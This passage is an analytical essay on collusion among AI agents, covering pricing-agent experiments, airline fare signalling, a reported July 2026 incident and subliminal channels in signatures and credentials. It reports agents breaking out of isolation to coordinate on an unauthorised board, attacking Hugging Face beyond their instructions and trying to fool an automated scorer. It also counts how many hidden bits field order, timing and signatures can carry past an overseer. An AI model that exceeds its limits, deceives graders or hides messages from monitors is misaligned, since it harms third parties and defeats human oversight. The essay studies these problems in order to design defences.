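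To find out why, they reset old runs to an early period and replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the agent's next price by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the gap between cost and the monopoly price. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered prices by about as much. The agents also responded weakly to each other's moves. With the profit-stressing prompt, a price cut of 0.10 by one firm was associated with a cut of about 0.01 by the other in the next period. Fear of retaliation is therefore probably part of the explanation, but these effects are too small to account for most of the difference from 1.47.

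Fish and colleagues would call this collusion, because they treat the outcome as sufficient. Under the two-part test, it is harm without a breach. Each agent did what its principal asked, nobody had forbidden the conduct, and a court would find no agreement. Both principals may have acted in good faith. GPT-4 answered no when the researchers asked whether it would lead a merchant into a cartel.

This result is uncomfortable for the two-part test, since customers pay the higher price whether or not the agents collude. But if an outcome alone could prove collusion, an agent would be colluding whenever it noticed that its rival would match a price cut, which is ordinary business judgment. A platform that wants to prevent such pricing can hide rivals' past prices from the agents or ban particular strategies. Agents that coordinate in breach of such a ban would be colluding.

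### The airline tariff case

In December 1992 the US Department of Justice sued eight airlines and the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), which the airlines owned. ATP collected fares from almost every domestic airline and sent them to the computer systems that travel agents used for bookings. It also sent each airline its rivals' fare changes. The industry needed such a service because airlines constantly changed thousands of fares.

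In the fare data, an airline could give a fare a first ticket date, when it was supposed to go on sale, or a last ticket date, when it was supposed to end. These dates were in footnotes, each with a short code such as "A" or "32". *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994), the Department of Justice's notice explaining the settlement, describes how airlines used these fields to negotiate. An airline that wanted higher fares filed them with a first ticket date in the future. Nobody could buy them yet, so the airline lost no sales by proposing them. Rivals that agreed filed the same fares with the same date, and rivals that wanted something else filed counterproposals. The airlines kept postponing the date until they all agreed. They used the same footnote code to show which fares belonged to the same offer.

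In April 1989, for example, American discounted a few daily flights between Dallas and Chicago, and Delta extended the discount to all its flights on the route. American matched Delta but added a last ticket date only a few days away, and also filed a version of the discount limited to two flights, with a first ticket date in the future. Then it filed the same low fares between Dallas and Atlanta, both Delta hubs, with the same footnote code and last ticket date. A Delta employee called this an "obvious retaliation". Delta limited its own discount to two flights, and American withdrew the Atlanta fares before their last ticket date. The price of a round trip between Dallas and Chicago rose by as much as $138 for many travellers.

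This case falls between open agreement and private code. The airlines could all see the footnote codes, and their software sorted each day's changes and revealed the patterns. Travel agents saw one market at a time, and their screens didn't show the codes.

The settlement let airlines go on publishing fares. To separate information from signalling, the department looked at whether a passenger could use what an airline published:

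| Field or practice | What the settlement did | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fares now on sale, including for travel months away | Allowed them | Passengers can buy them |
| First ticket dates | Banned them entirely | Nobody can buy the fare yet |
| Last ticket dates | Allowed them mainly on fares the airline advertises to the public, or to match a rival's sale | An advertised date informs passengers |
| Two footnote codes with the same content, or a code for an empty footnote | Banned them | The extra code can only link fares or attract rivals' attention |
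| Fares meant solely to communicate planned changes | Banned them | No sensible passenger would buy them |

ATP also had to stop showing airlines fare changes before sending those changes to the booking systems. But airlines could still set their own prices in response to rivals' public fares, so the settlement did not prohibit parallel conduct. The same approach could work on the salt platform. Suppliers could post a delivery date if the city can order salt for that date, and the operator could remove optional fields that don't affect any order.

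Only one person commented on the settlement, a traveller named Michael London who also owned shares in one of the airlines. He objected that advance notice of lower fares had helped him save money. The Department of Justice replied that such fares changed constantly and often never went on sale. By its own figures, ticket dates were wrong 54% of the time. Many dates were still right, so the ban probably deprived some passengers of useful notice. The department weighed this against the damage from coordination. Its economic expert estimated that a single agreement had cost passengers at least $11 million in 29 of the 400 markets it affected.

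The airlines settled without a trial, in an agreement stating that they admitted nothing, so no court ruled on whether these events amounted to price fixing. A judge reviewed the earlier settlement with two of the airlines, United and USAir, and found it in the public interest. The department explained that it had not brought criminal charges because regulators had once required the practice at issue, filing fare changes in advance. That history would have made it much harder to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the airlines intended to fix prices.

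### Five hard cases

The salt tender can show where the definitions disagree.

| Case | Hidden from the operator? | Does it harm anyone? | Does it break a rule? | Collusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city's agent and A's agent negotiate in encrypted messages, as the platform allows | Yes, if it has no key | No | No | No |
| A and B declare a joint bid because neither has enough salt alone | No | No | No, if the tender allows it | No |
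| A and B publish a signed promise not to sell below £72,000 | No | Yes, the city | Yes | Yes |
| A's agent warns B's agent of a fraudster, against instructions | Perhaps | No, if the warning is right | Yes | No |
| The agents rig the bids, so both suppliers gain and the city overpays | Usually | Yes, the city | Yes | Yes |

Encrypted negotiation is easy to judge if the rules say who may hold the key. On a tendering platform, the city's auditor, rather than the operator, may be the right party to hold it. If the rules give the auditor a key and the agents switch to their own, they have broken a rule. That is a good reason to investigate them, but it is collusion only if their coordination harms someone or would harm someone if it succeeded.

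A joint bid is harder to defend when the suppliers don't need each other. If A and B have 500 tonnes of salt each, their joint bid gives the city an offer it would not otherwise have. If each has 1,000 tonnes, the joint bid removes the only competition, even if they declare it. The airline settlement made a similar distinction, allowing airlines to talk to each other when this was reasonably necessary to set a joint fare, such as the price of a journey on two carriers.

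The signed promise doesn't count as collusion under any definition that requires secrecy, including Agrawal and colleagues' definition. Yet it may well be the most effective cartel of the five cases, because each supplier can prove what the other promised and neither has to worry that an impostor made the offer. Agents also signed their messages in a real case in July 2026, on an unauthorised message board.

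The warning about a fraudster is the hardest case for a definition based on rules alone. Suppose the platform forbids rival suppliers' agents from contacting each other during a tender, and A's agent discovers that a supposed buyer is collecting prices for resale. If it warns B's agent, it breaks the rule, but both principals benefit and only the fraudster, who has no right to the prices, loses. Calling this collusion would put it in the same class as bid rigging. The operator may still want to punish the warning, because the agents could use the same channel to share prices. And if A's agent is wrong, the two suppliers will have harmed an honest buyer by jointly refusing to deal with them. A platform can avoid most of the problem by giving agents a way to report suspected fraud to the operator.

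A definition of collusion has to count harm to third parties, because no supplier in the rigged tender has a complaint. A definition that counted only harm to the agents' own principals would miss this case, and so would an overseer that checked only whether each agent had followed its principal's instructions. The suppliers' liability depends on what they knew. In Glad's view, intent lies in the human decision to contribute to a system and rely on it, even if an agent does the coordinating. A company that knowingly sends its agent to fix prices with a rival's agent would then be as guilty as one that sends a sales manager.

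### Is the idea too vague to enforce?

A developer might object that nobody can obey a rule against "undesired coordination" without knowing whose wishes count. The city, the suppliers and the operator want different things. An overseer could use such a rule to label any exchange it disliked as collusion after the fact, and cautious developers might stop their agents from making joint bids or sending useful warnings.

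The objection holds for rules but not for research. Hammond and colleagues need a broad term to group failures worth studying, and falling under it carries no penalty. Enforcement needs a narrower definition, and recent cases suggest that regulators can provide one. RealPage, for example, sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and the Department of Justice objected that it pooled rival landlords' private data. Under a November 2025 settlement, which Glad describes, RealPage may use only rental data that is at least twelve months old and may not report rents for any area smaller than a state, and an engineer can check whether it meets both limits.

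Exact rules encourage workarounds, however. An airline that could no longer use footnote codes might have linked two fares by giving both the same odd travel date. The airline settlement therefore also banned any "similar designating mechanism", along with fares meant solely to communicate planned changes. To apply these clauses, an investigator has to judge purpose, which is harder than checking whether a field is empty. But whether a fare or code had any use besides communication is a much narrower question than whether coordination is desirable.

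Courts also have trouble deciding what counts as an agreement when companies set prices through software. In December 2024 a court in Seattle let a case against the software company Yardi go ahead, holding that the alleged price fixing through an algorithm could be illegal without proof of its effect on the market. Courts dismissed two similar cases about hotel software, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged an agreement among the hotels themselves. These were all civil cases, and A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered pricing tools*, a law firm's note on Glad's speech, points out that courts have not yet tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms. A 2015 criminal case involving such algorithms ended in a plea deal. Glad's account of intent is therefore a prosecutor's position, which no criminal court has yet applied to a company whose agent fixed a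 price with another agent.

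## Agents that signed their messages on an unauthorised board, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them found and began using a shared message board. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 13 July, as the attack was winding down, some agents started signing their messages and others started checking the signatures, all without being told to.

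The main account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models, and two of its staff spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning. This was far too much for three people to read, so they left most of the analysis to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and they warn that these agents made mistakes. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and nearly all the others ran on an OpenAI research model that the company did not intend to release.

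This was collusion by the two-part test. The agents' instructions allowed them to use one specified flaw in one target program, and they knew that Hugging Face was out of bounds. The attack harmed Hugging Face, and other work on the board compromised OpenAI's own systems. Signatures played little part in the attack, which several hundred agents coordinated using names that nobody could verify. It peaked on 11 July, two days before any agent signed a message, and the agents that had led it stopped running early on 12 July.

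### Names that anyone could use

Each agent chose its own name and wrote it into its messages. Many named themselves after their tasks, and the names were often similar because OpenAI had given some tasks to several agents. One newcomer had the same task as PHASEONE10841, the agent that had started the board, and noted in its reasoning that it needed a name that would tell the two apart. METR was at first unsure whether a name always referred to the same agent. A fuller set of transcripts showed that it usually did, with some cases of mistaken identity.

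Mistaken identity mattered because the agents gave each other orders. They posted HOLD to tell others to wait, GO to tell them to proceed and VETO to block a plan. Shared files also had recognised "owners", and only the owner could write to a file. When one file disappeared after its owner had gone silent, a teammate had a backup but hesitated to break this rule. The teammate announced a countdown and uploaded the backup when nobody vetoed. The owner accepted this on its return. The arrangement worked because nobody abused it, but any agent on the board could have posted a VETO in a teammate's name.

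### Two hours on 13 July

Around 07:00 UTC on 13 July, an agent admitted on the board that it had accidentally posted as another agent and set off a response that nobody wanted. It blamed confusion over names. A different agent considered in its reasoning whether a message was a malicious fake: "Shared board unauthenticated, names can be posted by anyone."

An agent called CDA23 then announced that future GO orders would need a signature, citing a "spoof". It signed the announcement and posted a public key under its own name. The key was for Ed25519, a widely used signature method. An Ed25519 key takes 43 characters and a signature 86, so an agent could add the signature to the end of a message. The key first appears in METR's records at 07:33.

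CDA23 soon posted two more signed messages: a plan that asked some agents to hold, and a question. At least one agent checked all three signatures. At about 08:00 it replied that it had verified them and would hold. Another agent followed CDA23's example and made a key pair, which it meant to use only for important GO messages and acknowledgements. It had to deal with incompatible versions of a cryptography library before it could sign anything.

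By 09:51, nineteen agents had posted keys. METR counted 429 signed messages by the end of the day. CDA23 signed 90 of them, the five most-used keys accounted for 260, and three keys were used for only one message each.

These figures are probably a minimum, because METR searched for the most common signature format and some agents used slight variants. But they are more reliable than most of METR's counts, because checking a signature against a key doesn't require the judgment that sorting messages by topic does.

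METR compares the 429 signed messages with 63,363 meaningful ones, a share of about 0.7%. This share understates how readily the agents took up signing, because the 63,363 messages cover the whole week and most predate the first key. The total also equals the sum of METR's counts for questions, results and shared information, so it seems to leave out another 3,810 coordination messages, such as HOLD and GO, though adding them hardly changes the share. A better comparison would use only messages posted after 07:33 on 13 July, but METR gives no total for that period. It reports that a later group of agents rediscovered the board after 13 July, adopted the signing scheme and posted many more signed messages.

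However, the nineteen keys are not evidence of nineteen separate inventions, because the agents could all see CDA23's announcement and METR traced at least one later scheme to it. Personal mailboxes on the same board are better evidence of independent invention, since METR believes two agents came up with them separately. METR thinks CDA23 introduced signing so that agents could prove who was giving HOLD, GO and VETO orders. This explanation fits the announcement but is partly inference, because METR did not locate the transcript with CDA23's own reasoning.

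### Trust on first use

No certification authority had checked who owned these keys. The agents relied on trust on first use, in which a reader accepts the first key it sees under a name, remembers it and checks later messages against it. SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, commonly treats a server's key the same way.

Signatures can show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not who that holder is. Nothing tied CDA23's key to the messages posted under that name before 07:33, so another agent could have claimed the name first by posting its own key. Everyone who trusted the other agent's key would then have rejected the real CDA23 as an impostor. An agent that joined the board later and found two keys under one name would have had to work out which was older.

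Continuity is enough for an agent checking whether the order to proceed comes from whoever issued the plan an hour ago. The city buying road salt needs more than continuity, because it has to know which company will owe it the salt.

An agent could also repost an old signed GO, and the signature would still match. A timestamp in the signed text would expose the copy. Many messages on the board included one, but CDA23's format did not require it.

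At least one agent did not check a signature before acting on a message. In its reasoning, it considered whether to verify the message, noted that an agent called FreshX appeared to have signed it, and then ran a script. It then reported that it had acted "per SIGNED" authorisation. A forger could fool an agent like this without breaking Ed25519, by putting any 86 plausible characters where the signature should be. METR found this one case and did not measure how common the problem was.

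A valid signature also did not give an agent the right to issue orders. CDA23's authority rested on other agents' willingness to follow it, and OpenAI had delegated none. Signing did not make a message true, either. In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Simon (2026) drew on research into how people communicate in disasters to separate three questions about such a group: whether it coordinates well, whether its shared beliefs are accurate, and whether it stays within its authority. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had reached their answers, and they devoted much of their work to trying to fool it. OpenAI ran no such check, but the signature on a message repeating that belief would still have been valid.

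All of these agents came from one developer, so the case is limited evidence about agents that work for rivals. They had similar tasks and a common aim, so most had little to gain from impersonating each other. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in some settings, which might explain why they took orders from strangers. METR did not investigate this. Agents working for rival suppliers would have more reason to cheat and to doubt the keys that others posted. But any agent that can run ordinary cryptographic software can take the same technical steps, regardless of who developed the agent.

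It is also unclear how often agents would reach the point of signing. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) re-created only the start of the incident, with half of the agents unable to finish their work. One line in the configuration listing a shared board was enough for agents to begin coordinating on it. None of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board, so none passed its key to another agent. This fits METR's finding that the agents that looked for help usually had impossible tasks. The experiment did not test whether agents would go on to authenticate one another.

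### Self-chosen names on a public wiki

A separate incident shows that account names are weak evidence of identity when messages are unsigned. In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues (2026) report finding about 18,000 posts that agents had left on a small German-language wiki, mostly in June, to share answers to timed research questions. They think these agents were probably not the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that roughly half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), but the names alone could not have established that, because anyone could have chosen them. Some of the agents' posts even discussed how to impersonate the site's moderators.

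The number of names was also a poor guide to the number of agents. Lütje (2026), in *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, found 3,103 names in the archived edits but estimated that they came from only about 900 test runs (plausible range 800 to 1,400). Of these names, 43% appear only once. One sentence about a sixth round of questions appears sixteen times on a single page, under eleven names. The sixth round never took place, and the eleven names were not independent reports of it, because the agents were copying each other.

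Similar names did not reliably show that agents were on the same team either. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) split the names of 1,201 accounts into pieces such as "Research", "Helper" and "Scout". Only 6% of the pieces were new when an agent used them. Newcomers mostly reused pieces from names that had recently appeared on the wiki, so two agents called Scout may have been unrelated agents that arrived at about the same time.

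### What signatures give an investigator

Signatures would have helped the people studying the wiki. They had little else to connect one post with another, since Lütje counted 14,277 network addresses across 14,591 archived edits. They could have grouped signed posts by key, whatever names the agents used. They could also have told a message's author from an agent that copied it, provided the author had signed the message and the copier had not reposted all of it, including the signature.

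METR had a more direct way to attribute messages on the July board because OpenAI gave it the agents' transcripts. In a random sample of 100 messages, METR traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them. A monitor with access only to the messages cannot do this, so a signature may be the best available evidence that the same party wrote two of them.

The evidence is limited because a key generated by an agent doesn't identify the agent's principal, and agents that want to avoid attribution can change keys or not sign at all. The July board provides little evidence of what such agents would do, because METR found that the agents on it seldom seemed concerned about detection by humans. They aimed most of their deception at the automated scorer.

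The agents mostly wrote in clipped English that an overseer could read, though often with difficulty. METR noticed that other agents seemed to understand messages that made little sense out of context, perhaps because they ran on the same model and had similar tasks. On the board, 28 files were in the format that OpenSSL, a common encryption program, gives to files it encrypts, but the orders METR quotes, signed and unsigned, were readable. An overseer reading the board on 13 July could have seen that agents were coordinating an attack and which key had signed an order to hold.

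The signatures themselves are harder to read. METR tested whether they were valid, and a valid signature can still carry a hidden message.

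## Hidden messages in signatures and credentials

Many signature schemes allow more than one valid signature for the same message. If A's agent can produce four valid signatures for its £60,000 offer, it can send B's agent one of four hidden messages by choosing which to use, and the city still gets an authentic offer. Simmons found the first such channel, known as a subliminal channel, in a plan for counting nuclear missiles.

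### A sensor in every silo

*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts that in 1978 the United States was considering a scheme that would let the Soviet Union count American Minuteman missiles without finding out where they were. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's security engineering textbook, describes how giant trucks would move 100 missiles at random around a field of 1,000 silos. Observers would not be able to tell a loaded truck from an empty one, so a Soviet first strike would have to hit all 1,000 silos.

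Each silo would contain a Soviet sensor that detected whether a missile was there, signed the answer and sent it to Moscow through an American monitoring station. Moscow needed the signature because the Americans could otherwise have reported full silos as empty. The Americans needed to know that nothing left the silo except that one-bit answer. A signature with room for ten hidden bits could have told Moscow which silo the report came from, since ten bits can distinguish 1,024 possibilities.

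According to Klaus Schmeh's account on ScienceBlogs (2018), experts had already approved the plan when it reached Sandia, which was supposed to help only with the hardware. Simmons realised that if the Soviets designed the cryptographic part of the sensor, they could make it leak the location. The US National Security Agency accepted that this would work in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. The United States never used the system, and Simmons put that down to its cost. One of Schmeh's readers suspected that Simmons had confused the Minuteman with the MX missile, and Schmeh could not work out the original method from Simmons's published account.

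In the schemes that Simmons analysed first, hidden bits weakened the protection against forgery. Each hidden bit doubles the number of ciphertexts that the receiver will accept, so hiding ten bits in his test-ban example would raise a forger's chance of success from one in 65,536 to one in 64.

Digital signatures removed this trade-off. In the two signature schemes Simmons examined next, a 500-bit message would come with a signature of about 1,000 bits, of which only about 500 protected against forgery. The sender could use the rest for a hidden message without making forgery any easier for outsiders. By 1998 Simmons estimated that the most popular schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits in each signature.

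However, the receiver needed the signer's private key to read these large hidden messages. A would have to let B's agent sign contracts in A's name, which few companies would let a competitor do. *The Newton Channel* (Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues, 1996) showed that one of Simmons's two schemes, designed by Taher ElGamal, has a large channel that doesn't require sharing the private key. It also showed that the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), a later American standard, is not vulnerable in the same way. But even DSA has room for a short hidden message that the receiver can read without the private key. Anderson's textbook uses a ten-bit message as its example, which could be enough to identify a silo, and sixteen bits could be enough to rig the salt tender.

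### Counting the choices

If a sender can choose among *N* equally acceptable values, the choice can convey log₂ *N* bits. The partners only have to agree beforehand on what each value means. When the sender makes several independent choices, the numbers of options multiply, so the bits add.

Suppose A's agent presents a credential with ten fields, such as its name, issuer and expiry date, and the platform accepts them in any order. There are 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, so the order alone can convey log₂(10!), or about 21.8 bits. This is more than the two suppliers needed to rig the tender. If the platform fixes the order, it conveys no information.

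Even with a fixed order, an agent can send a hidden message through optional fields by choosing which ones to include. Ten fields allow 2¹⁰ combinations, or ten bits. To close this channel, the platform has to require every field and have agents enter a standard value, such as "none", where a field doesn't apply.

The same rule covers the other choices an agent makes while it authenticates itself. The sizes below are examples.

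| What the agent chooses | Options | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| The order of ten fields | 3,628,800 | 21.8 |
| Which of ten fields to include, in a fixed order | 1,024 | 10 |
| A random number of 128 bits | 2¹²⁸ | 128 |
| Which of four valid credentials to present | 4 | 2 |
| When to reply within ten seconds, to the nearest tenth | 100 | 6.6 |
| Whether to answer or abort | 2 | 1 |

These are maximums, and an agent that uses all the available capacity may be detected. Suppose nine in ten honest agents put the issuer before the expiry date. An agent that picks each order half the time will stand out once an overseer has seen enough of its credentials. If it instead matches the usual proportions, it can convey only about 0.47 bits per credential on average, rather than one. Replacing random numbers with a well-encrypted message leaves no such clue, because the overseer expects no pattern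 and the message has none.

Small capacities also add up. An agent that can start unlimited sessions can send one bit in each by completing or abandoning it, so sixteen sessions carry sixteen bits. Some connections fail for innocent reasons, so the partner will misread some bits, but it can ask for repeats, or the two agents can use an error-correcting code. An overseer therefore has to limit the number of failed sessions as well as the capacity of each session.

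### Fixed formats and the spectrum auctions

The simplest defence is a canonical format, in which each piece of content has exactly one permitted form. The Agent2Agent protocol partly does this, since both sides put an Agent Card's fields in a fixed order before they sign or check it. But each side does this on its own computer, and the card sent between them can have its fields in any order and still pass the signature check. The order of the fields in a ten-field card could therefore still carry up to 21.8 bits of hidden information.

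The platform operator can close this gap by rejecting cards that are out of order or by reordering them, which does not invalidate the signature. Lists inside a field are harder to fix. The protocol's sorting rule doesn't reorder them, so an agent that lists five skills can arrange them in 120 ways and convey 6.9 bits. Because the signature covers the list's order, the operator can't change that order without invalidating the signature. It would have to require alphabetical order and reject any card that doesn't comply.

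A canonical format also doesn't stop an agent from hiding a message in the values it chooses. If a delegation can expire at any second of a given day, the expiry time has 86,400 possible values and can carry 16.4 hidden bits. Hardly any honest user needs that precision, so the platform could require every delegation to expire at midnight.

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) faced the same problem in the 1990s, when it auctioned licences to use radio spectrum in many local markets. Bidders could see each other's bids over many rounds. Some used the last digits of a bid to name a market by its number. A bidder could end a bid in 264, for example, to warn a rival to stay out of market 264. Alwen, shelat and Visconti (2008) note in *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model* that bidders divided up licences cheaply through signalling, even though the rules prohibited explicit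 collusion.

The last three digits of a bid have 1,000 possible values, so they could carry about ten bits, enough to identify a silo. The signal was also cheap, since those digits add at most $999 to a bid of several million dollars. The FCC then restricted the amounts bidders could enter. A bidder choosing from nine amounts, for example, can still convey 3.2 bits, but choosing a higher amount now commits it to paying noticeably more. Bidders could also still signal by choosing which markets to bid on and when.

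The salt platform could do the same. If it accepts prices to the penny, the last five digits of each price have 100,000 possible values and can carry up to 16.6 bits. Accepting only whole thousands of pounds would remove that channel, and the city would lose very little, since a supplier will rarely win or lose a £60,000 contract by a few hundred pounds. This defence requires the operator to know which differences matter to honest users. Agents can still hide messages in those differences, and the defence doesn't work for fields whose values must be unpredictable.

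### Signatures with only one valid value

In another example of a harmful hidden message, from Anderson's textbook, the office that issues a digital passport or identity card hides the holder's HIV status or a criminal conviction in the signature. The holder would unknowingly reveal this information at every check. An issuer of agent credentials could use the same method to mark, for instance, which suppliers' agents are willing to collude.

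The remedy *Nuclear Command and Control* proposes is a signature scheme that leaves the signer no choice, such as RSA. In RSA's simpler versions, each message has exactly one valid signature under a properly formed key, and anyone with the public key can check that it has received that signature. By the counting rule, the signature then has no hidden capacity. (One widely used version of RSA adds a random value to each signature, so it would not do.)

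This defence depends on the key being properly formed. The overseer has to check this separately because some malformed keys allow several valid signatures for the same message. The signer can also hide information in the public key by choosing an unusual one, but only once per key. It can still convey hidden information by varying the text it signs, the key it uses and the time it takes to sign.

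Ed25519, the method that agents chose on the July message board, offers the same guarantee only if the signer is honest. Every Ed25519 signature depends on a secret number. In older schemes, the signer was supposed to pick this number at random. An Ed25519 signer is supposed to compute it from its private key and the message, so an honest signer always produces the same signature for the same message.

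The verifier can't check that the signer followed this rule, because that would require the private key. It checks only that the signature satisfies an equation, which holds for any secret number the signer might have used. There are about 2²⁵² such numbers, so a signature that passes every check could hide up to 252 bits. *A Subliminal Channel in EdDSA* demonstrated a high-capacity channel in the family of schemes to which Ed25519 belongs. It also noted that fast signatures make the problem worse, because software can sign every packet it sends instead of only when it logs in. The 429 signatures that METR counted on the July board could have held at most about 13.5 kilobytes of hidden data, but there is no evidence that they held any.

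An overseer might ask the agent to sign the same message twice. If the signatures differ, the agent has broken the rule. Matching signatures prove little, since a dishonest agent can store its first signature and send it again. An auditor that held the private key could check every signature by recomputing it, but it could also forge the agent's signature.

The overseer can instead inspect the hardware or software that produces the signatures. Anderson's textbook describes how designers of test-ban sensors planned to do this. One side would build several devices and the other would choose some to take apart. If one of ten devices is rigged and the inspectors dismantle nine at random, they have a 90% chance of finding it. The two sides would then seal the remaining device and bury it in concrete, where tampering would disturb its seismometers. A supplier's software lacks this protection because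 the supplier can update it after the inspection.

Hartl (2018), in *Subliminal channels in high-speed signatures*, writes that subliminal channels have been known and tolerated since the 1980s. Tolerating them was reasonable when the signer and the verifier wanted the same thing and no third party between them had a right to read the messages. It is harder to defend on a platform where rival suppliers' agents can see each other's signatures.

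### When the overseer adds the randomness

Some cryptographic values have to be random. For instance, A encrypts its bid with the city's public key, which B also has. If prices are in multiples of £100 below £200,000, there are only 2,000 possible bids. Without randomness in the encryption, B could encrypt all 2,000 and see which result matched A's. A's agent can hide a message in the randomness that prevents this.

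An overseer can remove that choice by contributing to the random value. Suppose A's agent and the platform each choose a number from 0 to 99, and the agent has to use the last two digits of the sum. If the platform chooses at random, the result is random whatever the agent chose. The agent must not be able to change its number after it learns the platform's, so it first sends a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The agent can reveal the number later but cannot change it.

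Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, built complete systems on this idea. Desmedt's warden not only reads messages but changes the values that pass through its hands, in a way that leaves the proof of authenticity intact. When A authenticates a message to B, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. A sends the message to the warden, who forwards it to B.
2. A sends a number that will serve as the basis for its proof. The warden checks its form, combines it with a random number of its own and sends the result to B.
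3. B replies with random yes-or-no values that determine what A must prove. B could hide a message in these, so the warden combines them with random values too, using a commitment so that neither can cheat.
4. A computes an answer that only the holder of its private key could give. The warden checks the answer, adjusts it to fit the random number it added earlier, and passes it on.
5. B checks the adjusted answer. The parties repeat the procedure from step 2 several times, so that an impostor can't get through by luck.

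B is convinced that the message came from A, but every number it receives has been mixed with the warden's randomness. The warden cannot forge A's messages, and the parties only have to trust it not to help anyone set up a hidden channel. The system also assumes that certain mathematical problems, such as factoring large numbers, are infeasible to solve, and that A has proved to the warden that its public key has the right form.

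A can still convey one bit by giving a wrong answer, which makes the warden halt the procedure. Desmedt doesn't count this as subliminal, because the warden notices and can punish A. B also can't be sure who caused the halt, since an outsider could cause one by injecting a fake message. This reasoning is a little weak for the salt tender, since one bit is enough to signal "A wins this one", and a supplier can blame a failed session on its network. A can also hide information in its public key when first publishing it, and in the timing of its messages, which needs a separate defence.

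The procedure convinces B only while it is running, but the city wants a signature it can show a court a year later. Desmedt also designed a version for signatures. A commits to a random value, the warden supplies another, and A has to sign using the product of the two. A then opens its commitment so the warden can check that it did. In the signature scheme Desmedt chose, those random values become public anyway. The same procedure would be dangerous with Ed25519, because anyone who learns the secret number behind a signature can compute the private key. Desmedt considered the signature version less practical than the one for authentication.

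### Cleaning up after a compromised computer

Signatures can also carry hidden messages that neither the agent nor its principal intends to send. Suppose the vendor of A's signing software has secretly altered it to leak A's lowest price. Neither A nor its agent knows about this, and every signature the software produces is valid.

After Edward Snowden's disclosures about tampering by American intelligence, *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* (Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, 2015) proposed a way to stop compromised computers from leaking secrets through their messages. A reverse firewall is a separate machine that modifies the messages a computer sends and receives. The firewall has access only to those messages and public information, not to the computer's keys or other secrets.

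Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz set three requirements for the firewall. The protocol must still work when A's computer is honest. It must keep the security it gives an honest computer even if someone has tampered with A's. And A's computer must be unable to leak anything through the firewall. They define this last requirement through a game in which an adversary designs a corrupt version of A's software, and a coin toss decides whether the firewall is placed in front of that version or an honest one. The adversary then tries to guess from the resulting messages which version produced them. If it can't do noticeably better than chance, the firewall has removed every hidden message, since even one readable bit would reveal the corrupt version.

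The firewall is not a trusted party, because the protocol has to be secure without it when A's computer is honest. A can also put several firewalls from different suppliers in a row, and only one of them has to work. This would suit the salt platform, where A, the operator and the city could each run one.

A reverse firewall doesn't work with every signature scheme. To remove a hidden message, the firewall has to replace a valid value with another valid value chosen at random. Some kinds of encryption allow this, so an operator could refresh the randomness in A's encrypted bid without being able to read the bid. But nobody without A's private key can feasibly turn one valid Ed25519 signature into a different one for the same message, so the operator could only block the signature or forward it with the hidden message intact. A platform that wants reverse firewalls would need either signatures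 with a single valid value, which need no refreshing, or a scheme that lets outsiders refresh signatures.

Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz show how to convert any protocol into one with the same function whose firewalls prevent leaks to an eavesdropper. Preventing leaks to the other party is harder and sometimes impossible. A commitment, for example, ends when the sender reveals the committed value. A corrupt sender can choose a value that encodes a secret, and a firewall that changed the value would defeat the purpose of the commitment. Similarly, no firewall can stop A's software from leaking information to the city through the price it offers.

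Their definitions don't cover timing, and they advise that real firewalls use a fixed delay between receiving a message and forwarding the reply. Later researchers have moved closer to practical systems. *Designing Reverse Firewalls for the Real World* presents a signed protocol for setting up and using a secure channel, and *Guarding the Signal* (Dodis, Magri and colleagues, 2025) addresses secure messaging.

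### Collusion-free protocols

Cryptographers who design protocols for several parties usually assume that the dishonest ones can talk to each other privately, so the protocol has to protect honest parties from a group that acts as one. Proofs based on this assumption are convincing, but the protocols don't try to prevent collusion. In *Collusion-Free Protocols*, Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005) asked whether a protocol could keep dishonest parties from coordinating any better than they could if each sat alone in a sealed room and dealt only with a trusted referee.

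Lepinski and colleagues used poker without a trusted dealer as their main example. Two players who secretly share information about their cards have a large advantage, and the random values in a cryptographic card game give them many places to hide it. The protocol needs those values to keep the cards secret, so the researchers had the players generate all of them in a preparatory stage, before anyone has cards. During the game, each player's choice of move then determines exactly one message that the others will accept. Players must also prove that they followed the protocol, and each proof has only one acceptable form.

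The preparatory stage needs physical envelopes. If a player chose its own secret keys, it could share them with an accomplice in advance, and the accomplice could read messages meant only for that player. So at the end of the stage, every player puts an unpredictable string for each of the others into a sealed envelope, and all the envelopes go on the table before anyone opens one. Each player's keys depend on the strings it receives. As long as one player is honest, no accomplice can know the keys in advance, and once the envelopes are open, everyone has to communicate in public.

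The result covers games with a finite number of stages in which everybody sees every move. Lepinski and colleagues proved that it fails for some games that don't meet these conditions, and for some games when there is no private physical channel such as the envelopes. Poker has a collusion-free protocol if players announce which cards they are replacing, but not if they reveal only how many. The result doesn't cover sealed-bid tenders, because bidders are not supposed to see each other's bids.

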